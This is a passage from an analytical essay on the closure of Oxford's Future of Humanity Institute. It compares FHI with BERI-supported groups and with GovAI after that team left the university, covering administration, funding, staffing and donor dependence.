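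The Uehiro Centre shows that the Faculty of Philosophy doesn't fall out with every institute funded by a private donor. The faculty also let GPI, which shared FHI's outlook and main funder, go on hiring during the freeze. CSER's university has hosted its research on human extinction for more than a decade without a public fight.

Comparing FHI with other institutes doesn't show how much each cause contributed at FHI, because the institutes differed in too many ways at once. FHI was bigger than GPI, more interdisciplinary, less interested in journals and worse at dealing with the Faculty. Any of these differences could explain why the two were treated differently, and they may well have reinforced each other. The most useful comparison would be with an institute as large and unconventional as FHI, in the same faculty, whose director got on well with the administrators, but Oxford never had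 one. FHI itself came closest in Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, but it was still small then.

These cases are also skewed towards institutes that survived. People remember CSER and CHAI partly because they lasted. A short project on catastrophic risk that lost its host's support and closed quietly would probably not appear in any comparison, and nobody knows how many such projects there were.

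## Working through outside charities, or leaving the university

Many research groups have found ways around slow university administration without falling out with their hosts. CHAI, which seems to get on well with Berkeley, has a charity that helps it with things universities can't easily do. FHI's AI governance team left Oxford altogether. Both routes help show whether being based at a university is worth the drawbacks.

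### Hiring and buying through a charity

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the charity that works with CHAI, is independent of the university despite its name. According to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Andrew Critch founded it in 2017 and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020. University groups and individual academics apply for its services, which are free because donors pay for them. BERI says common examples include equipment, software, food, an Uber account for travel, and experts hired to support research.

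Suppose a professor at Oxford needs an assistant for four months to clean up some data. Oxford usually takes seven weeks to get from advert to contract, which is about two-fifths of the length of the job, and authorisation and grading take more time. An outside charity first has to accept the professor's group as a collaborator, but only once. The professor then describes the work, and the charity checks that paying for it would serve its charitable purpose. Because the charity is a separate legal person, it can sign a contract with the assistant and pay them from its own bank account. The assistant sends the results to the professor without joining the university's staff.

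For equipment or a workshop, the charity pays the supplier or venue directly. The money never enters the university's accounts, so the university doesn't check the donor, record a restricted gift or take overhead.

BERI's total support since 2017 grew quickly. It was over $1 million in May 2020, when BERI opened its services to more groups, over $4 million according to BERI (2022), and over $6 million the next year, when BERI invited new applicants. In its goals for 2024, BERI counted 37 university groups and a full-time core staff of two, up from one.

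BERI's more recent figures are much larger. It reports over $33 million in programme spending since 2017 and over 550 people supported. The page's headline gives over 150 groups and projects, but the text below it gives over 115. The $33 million probably includes grants and whole projects, whereas the earlier totals covered only administrative and operational support, so the increase doesn't show that BERI's help to university groups grew fivefold in three years.

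The help is modest for a single group. The total rose by roughly $2 million between the 2022 and 2023 announcements, or about $54,000 for each of the 37 groups. That might pay for one assistant, but it could not have replaced the dozens of appointments FHI needed.

The demand for BERI's services supports FHI's complaint that universities are slow. BERI's donors agree, and Open Philanthropy gave $70,000 to enlarge the 2024 cohort because these services are hard or impossible to get through a university. But the demand also suggests that most groups can cope with slow administration if they have some help, so slowness alone is a weaker explanation for FHI's closure.

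### What can go wrong with a halfway arrangement

No host university seems to have complained about BERI in public, so the risks are mostly a matter of reasoning.

Paying staff through an outside charity splits accountability. An assistant hired this way takes instructions from a professor but is paid by the charity, which may be in another country. If the assistant mishandles personal data, or the professor treats the assistant badly, the university and the charity can each blame the other. The head of the host unit also answers for a group without knowing how many people work for it.

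FHI's position was especially unclear. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) states that the charity was affiliated with FHI and GPI, shared offices and collaborated extensively with them, and had at times given them grants. Both institutes were legally part of the University of Oxford, but this description might have left a philosopher in the Faculty unsure which organisation they belonged to.

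A host university may also resent donations that reach its institute through an outside charity. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which draws on American tax filings, lists a 2021 grant to BERI from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away. Its stated purposes included supporting FHI, CSER and several other projects. By then the Faculty had frozen FHI's fundraising. Giving to a separate charity was legal, and it isn't known whether the Faculty knew about the grant or minded. But a faculty trying to limit FHI's growth could easily have seen the grant as evasion, and it would have received no overhead for the rooms and administration it still provided.

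The arrangement also has to be set up before anyone needs it urgently, as FHI's Covid forecasters found when they turned to a charity that their funder had not vetted. And an outside charity can't give anyone a university post or a doctoral place. It works best for small, quick purchases by a group whose host is content for it to exist.

### Why the AI governance team left FHI

Allan Dafoe's team became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg writes that it left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the Faculty's administration. GovAI gave a different reason in its announcement that year. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company, but the university told the team that he could not also keep his Oxford post, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on that post.

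The announcement, which doesn't mention the freeze, adds that the team had already considered setting up a non-profit, partly because administrative overhead would be much lower. Most of its members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so the team needed a base in Oxford less than the rest of FHI did.

Both accounts are probably true. Dafoe's new job explains why the team left when it did, and the freeze would have made staying much less attractive because the team, FHI's largest, could not grow there. GovAI also had a reason to be tactful, because several people it expected to involve still needed the university's approval. Oxford could have agreed to the arrangement it refused, since in 2014 several of its computer scientists joined Google DeepMind and kept part-time posts at the university.

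The break was gradual. When GovAI relaunched around the start of 2022, it was in the same building as FHI, where its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still a research fellow. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which shared GovAI's aims in a way the university had not, became its new host and fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that handles a project's money and legal affairs. GovAI became fully independent only in 2024, when it left the sponsor, by then called Effective Ventures.

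### GovAI before and after

The team's size inside FHI is hard to establish. A photograph in Sandberg's report of the programme's launch in 2017 shows nine people, including Bostrom and some of FHI's administrators. The team's income is hard to separate from FHI's, because Open Philanthropy's 2018 award paid for AI governance and much else. In its report for that year, GovAI also thanked the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and the Future of Life Institute.

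The later figures come from GovAI's own reports, chiefly GovAI (2025) and GovAI (2026).

| | Around the relaunch | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Core team of ten, including Dafoe | 30 at the end of the year | 40 at the end of the year |
| Money | $3.8 million raised in 2021 | $6.07 million spent | $11.9 million spent |
| People on three-month fellowships | Not stated | 36 | 81, or 74 in the director's note |
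| Applications for fellowships | Not stated | 9,700 | 18,000 |

By the end of 2025, GovAI alone employed as many people as FHI had at its peak. It spent about £9 million that year, about nine times FHI's 2017 budget. Most of the growth came after the start of 2024, when GovAI had about 20 staff.

GovAI's director, Garfinkel, credits some of this to leaving Oxford. He wrote in its report for 2021 that the move had given it more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and starting new programmes. FHI's remaining staff could not do these things freely.

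Research output is harder to compare. The 2021 report lists 24 publications that the team wrote or contributed to, and the 2025 report lists 28, although GovAI had about four times as many people by then. The drop in publications per person is weak evidence of lower productivity, because the 2021 list includes work done mostly inside Oxford or by people with posts elsewhere, and some papers take far more work than others. GovAI also spent much of its later money on fellowships and advice. Its head of policy and research, Markus Anderljung, helped lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most powerful AI models.

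Independence has its own administrative costs. GovAI's operations team more than doubled in 2024, largely to take over work its sponsor had done. In 2025 about a fifth of its spending went on offices and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out new premises in London, and another fifth on lawyers, other contractors, events and travel. A university pays for many of these things out of overhead, while GovAI has to pay for them directly but can decide how much to spend.

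### Where other people from FHI went

Bostrom became principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, named after the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. Readers of Sandberg's report noticed that the Initiative's company had been registered in August 2023, and that its director was Toby Newberry, who had worked at FHI and GPI. The Faculty didn't decide against renewing FHI's contracts until later that year, so somebody seems to have been preparing to work outside Oxford before the decision.

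Sandberg moved to the Mimir Center at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, a research institute that isn't part of a university. Fin Moorhouse joined Forethought, where MacAskill also works. This Oxford non-profit, which is separate from the Forethought Foundation, studies how to prepare for very rapid progress in AI. No accounts of the staff and income of these three groups in 2026 have turned up, so their success is much harder to judge than GovAI's.

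Others joined larger institutions. Ord, one of FHI's longest-serving members, is still at Oxford as a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Jade Leung, an early member of the governance team, is the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the government's AI Security Institute. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano left long before the closure. Ough notes that after their time at FHI they helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their answers.

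In the discussion of Sandberg's report, Flynn wrote that dozens of organisations now carry on FHI's work and that its mission is "safe now". This is plausible for AI governance, but less obviously true of FHI's stranger subjects, such as the limits of what a future civilisation could achieve, which few employers hire people to study.

### What the leavers gave up

As part of a university that awards degrees, FHI could fund doctoral students. GovAI instead offers three-month fellowships and one-year visiting posts, which suit people who want to work in government or industry soon. GovAI says that about 60% of its fellows have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after the fellowship, and recent fellows have gone to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. Some of the rest return to graduate study, so GovAI still relies on universities to train people in depth. A committee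 hiring a professor of politics or philosophy would probably also give a GovAI post less weight than an Oxford one.

Peer review has become less central to GovAI's work. Its 2021 publication list names journals such as *Security Studies*, *The Journal of Politics* and *Science*. Its 2025 list gives titles and authors but no journals, and many of the links lead to GovAI's own website. Some of this work may have been peer reviewed anyway, and GovAI was still publishing in *Science* and at leading AI conferences in 2024.

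An independent institute can also arrange its own reviews. In December 2025 GovAI's Luca Righetti published a report on how AI might help a lone attacker start an epidemic. Under one set of assumptions, the annual probability of this happening rises from 0.15% to 1%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with outstanding records reviewed the report and reached similar central estimates, with a lot of uncertainty. Most journals would scrutinize such an estimate less, but a journal's editor, not the author's employer, chooses the reviewers and can refuse to publish.

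Of the things an institute can lose by leaving its university, academic standing depends most on timing. FHI needed that standing badly at first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had no academic position, and Ough describes Yudkowsky's work with Bostrom as bringing unorthodox ideas into academia. Cotton-Barratt remarked that FHI borrowed prestige from Oxford and repaid it with interest, which fits this history. He admitted the metaphor is imperfect, because FHI didn't lose any prestige by repaying it.

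If he is right, leaving harms an established group much less than a new one. GovAI had worked under Oxford's name for four years when it left, and governments already knew its researchers. It also kept some connections to Oxford. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists Robert Trager as GovAI's lead on international governance, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and a senior research fellow at the Blavatnik School. Trager can hold his Oxford posts alongside his GovAI one, although Oxford would not let Dafoe combine his with a post at DeepMind.

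A university researcher can also meet colleagues nearby who think the whole project is mistaken, while independent institutes tend to hire people who already believe in their mission. FHI could have made more use of this advantage. Sandberg suspects that its members developed a shared picture of the world that needed "more constant challenge", and he hopes for more institutes like FHI that don't think alike. Moving to Trajan House took FHI further from the philosophers who might have disagreed with it, though critics of longtermism at GPI worked in the same building.

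### Answering to donors

A faculty can't stop an institute from hiring once it has left the university, but the institute also loses an employer that might protect it from its donors. The Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford, which works with the university but is separate from it, is an extreme example. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, funds the institute, and his projected investment was £10 billion over a decade.

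Cherwell's *Larry Ellison scales back £10 billion Oxford science initiative* reports that Ellison scaled the plans back in 2025. He had committed only £2 billion. The institute's president, the medical scientist John Bell, left that September after clashing with Ellison and the chief operating officer over what Bell's side saw as a "downgraded vision". The institute's projects fell from between 10 and 20 to a handful, and Ellison cut its work on pandemic preparedness. One former employee complained of "a bait and switch".

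The university did better than the institute's own staff. According to Cherwell, the university still received £20 million a year from the institute, on top of a one-off payment of £30 million for scholarships. It had an agreement and many other sources of income. Ellison was still one of the richest people in the world, but employees whose projects he no longer wanted had little other support.

GovAI is less exposed because it has several funders and its own board. But by July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, and less than $800,000 from the next two sources together. In its report for 2024, GovAI said it wanted to rely less on a few donors and planned to hire a professional fundraiser. It needs about $1 million a month at its 2025 level of spending, so losing a major funder would soon lead to redundancies.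 BERI doesn't spread this risk widely either, since Tallinn and Open Philanthropy provided most of the money it had raised by July 2022.

Leaving also means that the institute must judge its donors and conflicts of interest itself. When GovAI announced its departure, a reader asked how a group co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies impartially. GovAI replied that staff would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict, and it later published a policy. Dafoe, the DeepMind employee, became president, an advisory role, and left the board in 2024. The same reader asked about an unfamiliar donor in the 2021 report. GovAI removed the name because the donor preferred to remain anonymous, and said only that the donor was a non-profit funded from outside the AI industry. These are reasonable answers, but outsiders have to trust GovAI's judgement. At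 Oxford, a committee that didn't depend on the money could have considered such a gift.

### Why GovAI's success is hard to interpret

GovAI was FHI's largest team and already had a reputation and interested donors. A weaker group would have found it harder to leave and might have closed without anyone noticing. GovAI's growth is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a typical university institute that tried to leave.

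Interest in AI also rose greatly in these years. The Institute for Law & AI, another independent group but one that was never part of FHI, grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025, according to LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), while applications for one of its fellowships rose from 638 to 6,089. Its staff grew slightly faster than GovAI's that year. Much of GovAI's expansion would probably have happened at any institute that worked on AI and was free to hire.

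But GovAI would not have been free to hire at FHI. Under the freeze, its fixed-term contracts would have run out like everyone else's, and by 2024 it would have had no institute to belong to. Leaving was clearly better for the team than staying in the Faculty of Philosophy, but it is much less certain that leaving was better than moving to a willing host. The Oxford Martin School might have been one, since it now houses very similar research and could have offered doctoral students and the Oxford name.
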